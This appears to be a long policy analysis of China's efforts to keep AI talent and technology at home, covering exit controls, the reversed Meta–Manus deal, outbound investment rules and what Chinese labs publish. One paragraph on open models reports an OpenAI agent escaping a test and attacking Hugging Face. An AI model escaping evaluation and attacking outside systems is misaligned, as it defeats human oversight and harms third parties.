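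The provisions also bring visa and emigration agents under closer supervision. Existing agents had 90 days from 15 September to register with the immigration authorities, and foreign companies may not offer such services inside China. Agents must refuse and report any request to arrange foreign residence or nationality that would break the rules for public officials and military personnel. The provisions do not name staff of private companies, but their list of covered groups is open-ended.

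The bans in Article 4 apply to Chinese citizens. CISTEC points out that the 2013 law already prevents foreigners from leaving if they are suspects or defendants in a criminal case, or if another law or regulation bars their exit. A foreign engineer at a Chinese laboratory who broke export rules could be stopped from leaving under that law.

In early September, the Cyberspace Administration of China tried to calm public worries about the provisions. It said in an online post that they are aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News as *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). This fairly describes the bans in Article 4, each of which requires some violation. It does not cover the AI staff who reportedly needed approval for ordinary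 trips even though no one had accused them of breaking the law.

Outside analysts have been more wary. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore argues that officials can define security violations vaguely and change the definition easily, so only actual cases will show how they use the power. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University thinks the provisions are partly a message that China will act against leaks in sensitive fields. The consultancy Trivium, quoted by ABC News, also saw them as a sign of how serious China is about keeping key technical knowledge at home. There appears to be no public case of officials using the technology ban against an AI researcher, so it is still unclear how they will apply it.

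### Secret-related personnel

China has long had published rules requiring people who work with state secrets to get approval before travelling abroad. The State Secrets Law sorts these "secret-related personnel" into three classes (core, important and general) according to how much secret material their posts involve. The authorities must refuse permission if they think a trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests.

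The controls continue after the person leaves the post. She must return any classified material, and a waiting period begins, during which she may not take a job or go abroad in breach of the secrecy rules. The law does not fix the length of this period, but in practice it is longer for more sensitive posts and can last several years. Some of what she knows will probably be out of date by the time it ends, but she must still keep the secrets.

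An Alibaba engineer who maintains a cloud system for classified government files could fall into this category. Lin's work involves no state secrets, so she is outside it and would face no waiting period if she resigned.

Lin's employer could hold her to a non-compete agreement instead. Chinese labour law allows these agreements for senior staff and others who know trade secrets, for up to two years after they leave and with monthly compensation. Such an agreement can keep Lin from joining a competitor, but it gives the company no right to keep her in the country. The Next Web reports that employers justify taking passports by saying the work may involve state or commercial secrets. The secrecy law's travel rules apply only to state secrets.

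The people Bloomberg described seem to be a different group from secret-related personnel, since a start-up founder can be important to the country without having seen a classified document. This may be why the agencies use an unpublished list. The published category of secret-related personnel would miss many of the researchers they worry about, and classifying ordinary commercial methods to cover those researchers would burden companies that need to sell their models and hire freely.

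### Which leaks travel limits stop

A foreign intelligence officer trying to recruit a Chinese AI researcher would rather meet her in Singapore than in Hangzhou, where state security officers could watch the meeting and arrest them both. Requiring approval for travel prevents some of these meetings abroad and lets officials spot unusual patterns, such as repeated applications to visit the same city. Foreign border officers also cannot search her laptop or detain her if she stays in China.

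Travel limits are most useful against foreign intelligence officers at the start of a recruitment. Even then, an officer can approach a researcher in Hangzhou online, or send someone to a conference in China as a visiting scientist. Once she has agreed to help, she may never need to go abroad again, because she can copy files at her desk. Travel limits also do not stop intruders who break into the laboratory's network from another country, since they do not need an insider.

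Refusing travel approval is more effective against poaching, because a researcher who takes a job in California normally has to move there. The salaries on offer make poaching a serious concern. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that American companies pay salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and that he was not surprised China wanted to keep its talent. But the approval requirement cannot stop foreign companies from hiring researchers who are already abroad, and they are easier to recruit. It also does not stop Lin from moving to another company in China, although the state may not see that as a loss.

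The effect on conference talk is harder to judge because it depends on how often officials refuse travel. If they approve Lin's trip to Singapore, the dinner takes place as before. If they refuse, she can present the paper by video and answer written questions. Foreigners then still get the paper but lose the unplanned conversation, where tacit knowledge is most likely to leak.

Requiring relatives to get travel approval probably does more to prevent emigration than espionage. A spouse who works in another field probably knows little about training methods, but a researcher may hesitate to stay abroad if her husband and child are still in Hangzhou and need permission to join her. Newtalk's article of 1 October reports speculation that officials will present the rule as protection for relatives, when their real aim is to stop whole families from leaving. The second motive is plausible, though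 the article gives no source for either. The rule also has a narrower security purpose, because a foreign intelligence service could approach or threaten a relative travelling alone.

Travel limits could make some leaks more likely, because resentment is a common motive for insiders. An engineer who has had to hand over her passport, or who cannot visit her parents abroad, has a new grievance against her employer and the state. No known case connects a leak from a Chinese laboratory with such a grievance, but a security officer would have to count it as a risk.

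Border officers should be able to stop anyone on a list easily, but choosing whom to list is harder. Job titles are a poor guide to who knows a valuable method, since a junior engineer who ran the experiments may know more of the details than the founder. Officials would miss that engineer if they listed only famous people, but listing everyone would force them to review many holidays and conference trips, most of them harmless. The Next Web similarly predicts that the controls will be harder to enforce as they spread.

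### The costs

The reported limits apply to people who have already become important, so an ambitious young engineer can avoid them by leaving early. Bloomberg drew this conclusion in September, and according to InternetUA's summary, specialists with global ambitions may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. If many left, China would lose them before they had done their best work and could not refuse them permission. This is a forecast, and the travel approvals are too recent for data to show such an effect.

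Researchers who are already abroad have to decide whether to return. Walsh thinks that China has done a "very good job" of bringing AI talent home in recent years, but joked that these might now be "one way journeys". A Chinese scientist in Toronto who is considering an offer from Alibaba has to weigh the chance that she, and perhaps her children, may later need permission to travel abroad. Damien Ma, the director of the research centre Carnegie China, told a Chinese-language newspaper in May that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent, Nusca reports.

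Niusha Shafiabady of Australian Catholic University sees a better case for the policy. She told Information Age that China may be trying to protect abilities it already has, as well as to catch up. She also recalled that American science rose partly because the country was open to European scientists around the Second World War. That history can be used to argue for the policy, because it shows how much a country can lose when its scientists leave, or against it, because the United States gained those scientists by being open.

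Researchers both share and gain knowledge at conferences, so one who misses a conference does not hear which approaches other laboratories have abandoned. ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, an analyst at the Singapore institute RSIS, on the combined effect of visa restrictions, export controls and travel scrutiny: "What stops moving is the tacit layer." Li expected elite researchers and founders to keep moving across borders, while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs found it harder. China's reported travel approvals would have the opposite effect because they single out the elite. Together, the two sets of barriers could restrict both groups.

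The harm travel restrictions do to a laboratory depends on how much it relies on people with foreign experience. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, traced the careers of the researchers named on five of DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had gone back to China.

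These figures suggest that DeepSeek could keep operating with much less foreign travel, because most of its authors had trained in China. But a substantial minority had returned from abroad, and travel limits might discourage others from doing the same. The papers predate the reported travel approvals, so the study describes the workforce that officials are now trying to keep, and cannot show how researchers have reacted.

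The Next Web cites an 89% fall in the migration of AI talent to the United States since 2017, but it gives no source and does not separate Chinese researchers from others. The fall began eight years before the first report of passports being held at DeepSeek. American visa policy and better jobs in other countries could account for much of it, so the figure does not show how much effect the Chinese limits have had.

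## Foreign investment, relocation and the Manus case

A foreign company that wants the knowledge in Lin Yue's laboratory could hire her or buy the laboratory. The need for travel approval might prevent the hire. A purchase brings the team's tacit knowledge as well as its files, because the new owner can ask the engineers about anything that isn't in the code. The owner can also decide what they work on next, so it gains the methods they develop later.

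Moving a laboratory abroad has much the same effect as selling it to a foreign buyer. If the founder opens an office in Singapore and takes 40 engineers with him, the team keeps its knowledge, and Chinese officials lose most of their day-to-day control over it. MOFCOM's interim rules require registration when listed technology passes to a foreign owner, but they do not seem to stop the sale. The AI company Manus moved to Singapore and was sold to an American buyer within about six months, and the Chinese government then made the buyer give the company back.

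### From Beijing to Meta

Manus makes an AI agent that does jobs such as market research and programming. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an article by a Chinese disputes lawyer, traces it to Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, established in April 2022. According to the Wall Street Journal, engineers there built the early version, and the founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28% of the company in early 2025. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., dates from about 2023.

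Manus opened to invited users in March 2025. That spring the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment, and one of its partners joined the board. In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

On 29 December 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta, and the deal closed before the end of the month. The companies never disclosed a price, but press estimates range from about $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Manus's early backers had reportedly included the Chinese technology company Tencent. A Meta spokesperson said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would end its operations in China, according to an Associated Press report published by Fortune (*Meta claims ‘no continuing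 Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’*, 2025). This promise may have helped Meta in Washington, but it also confirmed to Beijing that China was losing the whole company.

The Chinese inquiry began almost at once. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports that on 8 January 2026, MOFCOM spokesperson He Yadong said the ministry and other departments would assess the deal. They would check it against the rules on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border acquisitions. The ministry did not say that anyone had broken a rule.

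In March, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China for now. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* identifies them as Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao and describes exit bans. The Chambers article, which cites the Journal directly, says the newspaper described guidance, not a formal ban. MOFCOM said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter. "Exit ban" is therefore probably the wrong legal term, though the founders could hardly have treated the advice as optional while their company was under investigation.

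### The order of 27 April

The Office of the Working Mechanism for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, part of the NDRC, decided the case. Its one-sentence announcement gave no reasons. It prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required the parties to withdraw from the deal, without naming Meta, according to the Associated Press report in OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

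The office works under the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since January 2021. The measures cover direct and indirect foreign investment in sensitive fields, including key technologies and important internet services, if the investor gains actual control. An investor can have control without a majority of the shares. Kenneth Zhou explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that a material influence on a company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology is enough.

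A review can have three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the last. They may clear the investment, attach conditions or prohibit it. If the investor has already completed a prohibited deal, Article 12 requires it to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the investment. The Foreign Investment Law makes the decision final, so the parties cannot ask for an administrative review or go to court. They can negotiate before the decision, and the Chambers article suggests that the Manus order followed failed talks. The published decision does not show whether any talks took place.

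According to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), this was the first time China had used the measures to undo a completed deal. O'Melveny explains why officials may have preferred them to the other rules on MOFCOM's list. Export and data rules can stop a transfer of technology or data, but they don't let regulators reverse a change of owner. Competition law would have required evidence of harm to competition and a published decision with reasons.

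The export rules also did not clearly cover the product. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks the transfer of Manus's algorithms raised serious export control concerns. But the catalogue's restricted entry on AI interfaces covers only technology designed specifically for Chinese and China's minority languages, and no public evidence shows that Manus's agent fell within it. In October 2026, MOFCOM proposed new entries on agents that describe such a product much better.

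### Chinese authority over a Singapore company

An American company had bought a Singaporean one, so it is not obvious why the purchase counted as foreign investment in China. Lawyers have had to infer the reasoning because the order doesn't include it.

The Chambers article first traces China's territorial connection to the work done in Beijing, where the first company, the engineers and the early product were based. The order refers to the Manus "project", not to shares in a named company. In the article's reading, officials treated the Beijing research, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous matter because the product, technology and team had stayed almost the same throughout. The Foreign Investment Law also covers investment in China made "directly or indirectly", so Meta could count as an indirect investor in a Chinese project even though it had bought a company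 abroad.

This reading fits the wording, but nobody has said how much Chinese work makes a foreign company a Chinese project. Manus counted as one, while a Singapore company that once paid two programmers in Wuhan presumably would not. Founders between those extremes cannot tell from a one-sentence order whether their companies count.

The United States also looked beyond a company's place of registration when it ordered ByteDance, whose parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, to sell TikTok's American business. The order followed a review of ByteDance's 2017 purchase of the American app Musical.ly. TikTok's connection to the United States was easier to see than Manus's connection to China, because TikTok still had American users, data and operations, while Manus had left China before Meta bought it.

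Meta and Manus were both based outside China and might have been able to ignore the measures, but the two founders were reportedly inside the country and had been advised to stay. Their presence there probably gave officials more leverage than the text of the measures did.

### Undoing the purchase

CGTN (2026) reports that Meta considered the two teams "deeply integrated" by the time of the order. The separation took until the end of the summer. On 11 August, Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would become independent again and delete some users' data created since 29 December. Affected users could back up their data first and restore it from 25 August. Manus attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions" but did not name them.

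Some of Manus's former investors bought it back for $2 billion. They included Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, according to a person close to the company cited in Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). Benchmark, the largest shareholder before the sale to Meta, did not take part. On 1 September, Manus announced that it had formally resumed independent operations under its founding team.

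The order returned the company, the team and the right to direct them, but it could not undo what Meta's engineers had learned from their new colleagues in the four months before the order, or in any contact that continued until September. A review before a sale is therefore far more useful for protecting tacit knowledge than an order to undo the sale.

### The provisions of July 2026

The State Council's provisions on outbound investment, in force since 1 July, give officials more chances to act before a sale. The government published them on 1 June 2026, about a month after the Manus order. Most of the drafting must have come before the order, because a month is too short for the consultation that officials described to Xinhua. They said the Ministry of Justice had held three rounds with more than 100 bodies, according to Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound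 Investment Regulations*. This makes Rong's view that the provisions are a response to Manus doubtful, though the sale in December may have influenced the drafting.

The older rules covered Chinese companies that bought shares abroad. The new provisions also cover individuals resident in China, including founders who hold foreign companies in their own names. Suppose the founder of Lin's laboratory wants to move it to Singapore in stages. The table follows the text of Articles 2, 13, 15 and 33.

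| Step | Treatment under the provisions |
|---|---|
| He puts his savings into a new Singapore company | Outbound investment by an individual; ministries are to write the detailed rules |
| The laboratory contributes code or patents to the new company | Outbound investment; an export licence as well if the technology is restricted |
| He sends engineers to work there, or trains its staff from Hangzhou | Forbidden if this transfers prohibited technology; needs a licence if the technology is restricted |
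| He later sells the Singapore company | Possible security review of the sale |
| He invests the proceeds in another foreign company | Covered as reinvestment |

Article 13, the basis for the third row, comes closest to controlling tacit knowledge. Earlier export rules focused on formal transfers such as licences, patent assignments and source code deliveries. Morrison Foerster's *China's ODI Rules Just Changed* (2026) lists other ways a company's capabilities can move abroad: engineers relocate, a foreign office continues a project begun in China, or staff overseas log in to a code repository in China. Article 13 names several of these channels, including sending technical staff abroad, giving cross-border guidance and arranging training.

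Article 13 applies only to technology whose export China already prohibits or restricts. The October draft's AI entries are not yet in force, so a team that moves abroad with an unlisted method for training language models does not break it. Officials would have to rely on Article 15, which lets them review any outbound investment that may affect national security, as well as later transfers of the assets. Freshfields' *PRC’s first overarching outbound investment regulation* says that seconding key technical staff abroad could lead to such a review even if nobody buys a share.

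The foreign investment rules largely don't apply to Lin. If she resigns and takes a salaried job in Singapore, she is not an investor, and her new employer is not making a Chinese investment abroad. She may well be an investor, though, if she founds a company there with two colleagues.

A founder who puts 10 million yuan into a foreign company without the required approval or filing faces a fine of only 10,000 to 50,000 yuan, or up to 100,000 if he refuses to correct the violation. Officials can also confiscate his illegal gains, which could far exceed the fine after a profitable sale. They can bar him from investing abroad for one to three years and, if he refuses to comply, make him sell his shares.

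Founders who have already left China face two uncertainties. Morrison Foerster warns that officials might use Article 15 to review old deals, as the American authorities did after Congress widened their powers in 2018. Yu, Xie and Huang (2026) argue in *当对外投资监管延伸至个人*, a briefing from the law firm Han Kun, that the provisions may cover the Singapore companies of Chinese passport holders who settled there years ago, even if they have permanent residence. The provisions refer to residents of China, so this is a warning about how officials might apply them. When the provisions came out in June, there were no detailed rules for individuals and no procedure for the security review.

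### DeepSeek's investors and recruiters

A foreign investor can learn a good deal about a laboratory without buying it. Before investing, it will want to know about the laboratory's next model, chip supply and most important staff. A foreign intelligence service might use a venture capital fund as cover to ask the same questions.

This could explain why Zhejiang officials were reportedly vetting DeepSeek's potential investors in March 2025. The evidence is thin, since The Decoder reported the claim second-hand and cited no named official, document or example of an investor being turned away. It suggested that the aim was to prevent leaks and unauthorised acquisitions. The foreign investment measures would not explain the vetting, because they cover investments, not introductory meetings. Informal vetting by a provincial government is still plausible because it needs no legal basis, as with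 travel advice.

There is even less evidence for the related claim that officials told recruiters to leave DeepSeek's staff alone, although a government worried about poaching would have reason to give such an instruction. The Decoder's account does not mention recruiters, and the claim is hard to trace to any named source.

### Defence or deterrent

Supporters of the Manus order say it protects technology that China helped to build. The Chambers article argues that founders use China's data, inexpensive engineers, infrastructure and cheap electricity to develop a product, then change the company's nationality and sell it to a large American company. Rong reports that an institute at Fudan University in Shanghai criticised Manus's move as "going abroad by taking a bath", meaning that a company washes off its origins. Kenneth Zhou takes the order to show that a business built with Chinese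 technology and talent remains Chinese in character after it relocates. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI* calls the deal unusual and says the order does not prevent other companies from expanding abroad.

The opposing argument is that future founders may leave China sooner. China's claim to Manus rested on work done in Beijing, so a founder who expects to sell to an American company can weaken any such claim by leaving before writing any code. China would then lose even the early years of development, which Manus spent in Beijing. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, makes a broader version of this argument, warning that the September exit rules and the curbs on capital "could further erode confidence, accelerate capital flight" (Prior, 2026, *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*).

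A founder who leaves early gives up the cheap engineers and easy hiring that made China attractive, and if the Han Kun lawyers are right, the rules may still apply to him because he holds a Chinese passport. Some founders will think leaving is worthwhile even so, especially those who already study or work abroad.

There is little evidence so far of either response. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports a chilling effect on Chinese technology founders, and O'Melveny predicted one for cross-border deals. But reluctance to sell to Americans is what the order's supporters wanted, and it doesn't show that founders are leaving sooner. Prior cites an estimate that about $1 trillion of Chinese wealth left the country in 2025, but that was before the order and mostly unrelated to AI.

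Events since April fit the defenders' view slightly better. Manus is independent again, with its founders in charge and Tencent among its owners. Rong reports that DeepSeek's latest funding round has grown to 100 billion yuan and that Moonshot plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027, so the leading companies can apparently raise large sums without an American buyer. But these established companies have much to lose by moving. The people most likely to leave early are those who have not yet founded a company, and there appears to be no published count of how many founders now register their first company in Singapore instead of Beijing.

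## What Chinese laboratories still publish

The Chinese government made Meta give up Manus, and it reportedly decides whether some AI researchers may travel abroad. In the same year, Chinese companies released several of their best models for anyone to download, along with long reports on how they had built them. Since American engineers can read about DeepSeek's methods, what officials gain by limiting where DeepSeek's own engineers go depends on what the reports leave out.

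### DeepSeek's V4 report

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models whose weights DeepSeek published. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Each of its 61 layers contains 384 small networks, called experts, and a router picks six of them for each token. The report gives dozens of such numbers. DeepSeek also published the code for running the model, which contains details missing from the report. Another laboratory could use the report and the code to rebuild the design.

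The main novelty is a way to handle long documents with less computation and memory. An ordinary language model compares each new token with every earlier one, which takes a great deal of computation when there are a million of them. V4-Pro alternates between two shortcuts. Some layers merge every four tokens into one entry and use only the 1,024 most relevant entries. Others merge every 128 tokens, which turns a million tokens into about 7,800 entries, and use them all. At that length, according to the report, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the memory for stored text that DeepSeek's previous model needed.

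The report discloses nearly as much about training. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, starting with passages of about 4,000 tokens and lengthening them in stages to a million. The report gives the name and settings of the method that adjusted the model's weights after each batch of text.

DeepSeek also reports that the model's error sometimes jumped during training, and that going back to an earlier saved copy helped only for a while. It traced the jumps to the experts and found two remedies. One lets the router choose experts using a slightly older copy of the weights, and switches on automatically after a jump. The other caps certain values inside the experts at 10. DeepSeek admits that it does not fully understand why either works. In describing them, it published the kind of trick that Lin Yue might have explained over dinner in Singapore.

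DeepSeek then trained more than ten specialist models, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and used them to teach a single general model. This student writes an answer, and training pushes its choice of words towards what the specialists would have chosen. In simplified form, training tries to reduce this sum:

w₁ × D(student, specialist 1) + w₂ × D(student, specialist 2) + …

D measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from a specialist's, and each w sets how much that specialist counts. The report gives the formula but not the values of w.

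The main text also gives no training cost or chip-hours. An outsider can still estimate the computation with the rule of thumb for the draft export limit. Multiplying 6 × 49 billion active parameters × 33 trillion tokens gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of the limit. This estimate leaves out the specialist models and the later stages of training. Converting it to a cost would require knowing which chips DeepSeek used and how efficiently they ran.

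DeepSeek's report lists its authors in an appendix. Researchers at the Hoover Institution used the names on earlier DeepSeek papers to trace the careers of its staff, and a foreign recruiter or intelligence service could do the same. The main text also reports survey responses from 85 DeepSeek developers and researchers about using V4-Pro for their daily programming.

### What DeepSeek left out

| Subject | What the report gives | What it leaves out |
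|---|---|---|
| Weights | Both general models | The specialist models |
| Design | Layers, experts and attention | Which parts the model could do without |
| Data | Amount and broad categories | Exact sources and proportions |
| Training | Main settings and order of stages | Cost, chip-hours and the length of some stages |
| Later training | Method and formula | How much each specialist counts |
| Code | Code for running the model and one fast routine for its experts | The full training system |
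| Plans | General directions | Designs in progress |

The most valuable omission may be details about the data. In the report, DeepSeek says that it used web pages, code, mathematics and long documents, with an emphasis on scientific papers, and that it filtered out machine-generated pages. A competitor could have guessed most of this, and would learn more from the proportions, the filters and the sources that DeepSeek tried and rejected.

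Failed experiments are mostly missing too. To reduce risk, DeepSeek kept many components it had already tested, and it concedes in the report that this made the design rather complex. It planned to find out later which were essential. A laboratory that copies V4-Pro therefore also copies its unnecessary parts, whereas DeepSeek's engineers may by now know which to remove.

DeepSeek's next release shows how much a report can omit about work in progress. On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, which beat V4-Pro on its benchmarks with about a third as many parameters (552 billion). The new model has a different design, a causal encoder–decoder that uses 8 billion parameters for input and 16 billion for output. The V4 report mentioned work on image understanding, which V4.1-Flash has, but did not list the encoder–decoder among its future directions. A spy with access to DeepSeek's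 internal tests that summer would probably have learned about the design before any outside reader.

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has sections on the model's new design and on the systems DeepSeek used to train it. DeepSeek also offers the model's weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

### What weights reveal about methods

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). Outside researchers soon began analysing the model, which supports the RAND study's warning that weights can reveal innovations.

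*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) worked out the arrangement of K3's 93 layers from the configuration file released with the weights. Sixty-nine layers keep only a running summary of the preceding text, and the other 24 can access all of it. Moonshot had used almost the same proportion in an earlier model with about one fifty-eighth as many parameters, so it seems to have tried the design at small scale first. The paper could not do the same for another developer's 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship, previewed three days after K3, because that developer had not disclosed its layout.

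*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) analysed the 186 sets of learned weights that help determine which earlier parts of the network K3's later layers draw on. This kind of work can show how a finished model operates, but it can't recover the complete training data or the designs that Moonshot abandoned.

Moonshot published a technical report and three tools it had used in training, as well as the weights. In a statement carried in *Kimi K3开放日*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the company said the report covers the training method, experiments on individual parts of the design, and results from nearly 20 internal tests. The tools include one for communication between chips and one for running the simulated environments in which agents practise.

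Even so, K3's strength comes partly from training and data recipes that the downloaded files do not contain. The launch post on Kimi's website says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, and credits improvements in these recipes as well as the new design.

### Six laboratories

| Laboratory | Leading or best-known model in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, then V4.1-Flash | Open, with few conditions |
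| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Open, under Moonshot's own licence |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | Open version, according to Rong |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | Open |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Unclear for its best version |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.0 | Closed |

DeepSeek and Moonshot are the clearest examples of companies publishing their best work. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai each have both open and closed models, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). An open version of a model may also differ from the one the company sells. Calling all three "open" because of one well-known release is therefore risky.

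There is little sign that any of the six became much more closed during 2026, though some delayed releases or attached conditions to them. Moonshot sold access to K3 for 11 days before releasing the weights. Its statement allows anyone to use the model for internal research or in a product for end users, but refers people with other uses to the licence. DeepSeek published the smallest model of its new family first and, as of September, had not released the larger V4.1-Pro.

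### Why companies publish

Publishing a model makes it harder to charge for. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains that after DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025, other companies could rent chips and offer the same model, so no single seller could set the price. The same paper finds that Moonshot did not price K3 as a cheap substitute. When K3 came out, it was close to the best closed models on popular tests, and it came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one test of agents doing office work.

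In return, open models win customers abroad. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium, argued on the Trivium China Podcast that companies all over the world want cheap AI that they can control, and that hardly any competitive American models offer this. As a recent example, she cited an OpenAI agent that escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead.

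Openness also brings a company attention. In its launch post, Moonshot claimed that Kimi models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months. Recruitment is another plausible motive, since engineers can put their names to work read across the field, but there is little direct evidence for it.

Publishing can also get outsiders to do work that helps the company. DeepSeek's V4 report includes advice to chipmakers on how to balance computing speed against the speed of the links between chips. If chipmakers follow this advice, DeepSeek's models will run better on the next generation of hardware.

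The state has its own reasons to support open models. According to Schaefer, people in China have hoped for 15 years that the country could develop an alternative to American technology for foreigners to adopt, and open models are its best chance so far. She thinks their long-term prospects are especially good in poorer countries, where companies and public bodies cannot afford the alternatives. In his speech to the World AI Conference, President Xi Jinping urged countries to "encourage open source development and cooperative sharing", but he also called for stronger laws and monitoring to keep AI under human control.

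### The talks of July 2026

While Xi was praising openness, his officials were discussing restrictions on foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report of 8 July. Over the previous month, MOFCOM had led meetings on the subject with leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and NDRC officials had attended. Reuters relied on three people familiar with the talks, and neither the ministries nor the companies responded to its questions.

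Two of the sources said that participants had discussed limits on open models as well as closed ones. The scope was undecided, and the limits might have applied only to future models. A single source said officials had also raised the possibility of restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups, and of making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law.

The second of these could protect the technology of Lin's employer directly, so a prosecutor would no longer have to show that her method was a state secret or intelligence.

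Chinese legal experts had proposed a more detailed scheme with three tiers of control at a meeting in May, The Straits Times reports, citing a summary in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice. More advanced technology would need a security review. Developers could not publish the most sensitive models, or could offer them only within China.

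According to Schaefer, the officials worried that a company could not recall weights people had already downloaded, whereas it could withdraw a dangerous closed model the same day. They also worried that China might be blamed if someone used a Chinese model to attack another country. Because Chinese models were getting closer to the frontier, regulators had begun to ask what technology a foreign company could extract from the weights. Schaefer expected a compromise in which foreigners could use a new model online at once, but its weights would be released only after a security assessment or licensing.

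The draft that MOFCOM published on 16 October was milder than most of these ideas. As Schaefer expected, it does not restrict online access, but it offers new open-source releases an automatic licence instead of a strict review. The talks had reportedly also covered stopping foreign factories from making chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance, but the draft makes it easier for Chinese companies to have chips made abroad. It covers only exports, so the proposed offence for leaks remains unresolved.

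Companies kept releasing models. Moonshot launched K3 eight days after the Reuters report and published its weights as planned. On 17 October, the day after MOFCOM announced the draft, DeepSeek released an improved V4.1-Flash that came closer to the frontier, according to The Information's *DeepSeek's Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry*.

### How much is left to steal

There is generally little point in spying on Chinese laboratories for weights and designs they have released. Anybody can download V4-Pro, and the report probably explains its attention shortcuts better than a stolen file would. For some secrets, a spy would gain only a few months. An intelligence service that had obtained the encoder–decoder design in July could have read about it in September.

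The other view is that companies publish finished products and keep their unfinished work and tacit knowledge, which are more valuable. Moonshot's launch post supports this view. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model was already doing most of the team's work on optimising the routines that run on its chips. Moonshot was therefore using a strong model for its own research before outsiders could try it, and a foreign government that judged the company only by its public models would have underestimated it during those weeks.

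The second view is more convincing, because even the V4 report omits the data sources, most of the failed experiments and the next design, which are what a competitor would most want to ask about. The report may even help a competitor ask better questions. For example, it says that V4-Pro began with a longer period of ordinary attention than the smaller model, but not how long. An engineer who noticed the omission could ask a DeepSeek researcher for the number, and the answer might save an expensive experiment.

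Limits on travel can make sense alongside open publication, because a company can check a report line by line before releasing it, but nobody can check what Lin says in private conversation. The limits protect less information at a company that soon publishes what its engineers know than at one like Baidu, whose flagship model is closed.

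## How well the controls stop spies and intruders

American intelligence officials now say openly that they want information held by Chinese technology companies. On 8 September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, told a conference in Washington that much of the information the agency needs is in the private sector, the trade news site MeriTalk reports. American officials think the line between state and business is more blurred in China than in the United States (Νιάκα, *Η CIA αλλάζει στόχο*, 2026). Ellis therefore considers Chinese companies legitimate targets, especially in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology. Global Times objected in *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026) that, by this logic, the United States can treat anything in which China becomes competitive as a threat.

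Ellis had already told Axios in May 2025 that Chinese technology was a top priority for the CIA (*Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says*, 2025). Two months later he conceded that American intelligence had not watched technological and economic targets well enough in the past, according to The Washington Times (2025). The CIA therefore wants to get into places like Lin Yue's laboratory, but that does not mean it has succeeded.

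### Meeting a source in China

A human source is useful to an intelligence service only if the two can stay in contact secretly. In China, general surveillance probably does more to prevent secret contact than any rule about AI staff. Beijing has more than a million surveillance cameras, many linked to face recognition, according to a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2025).

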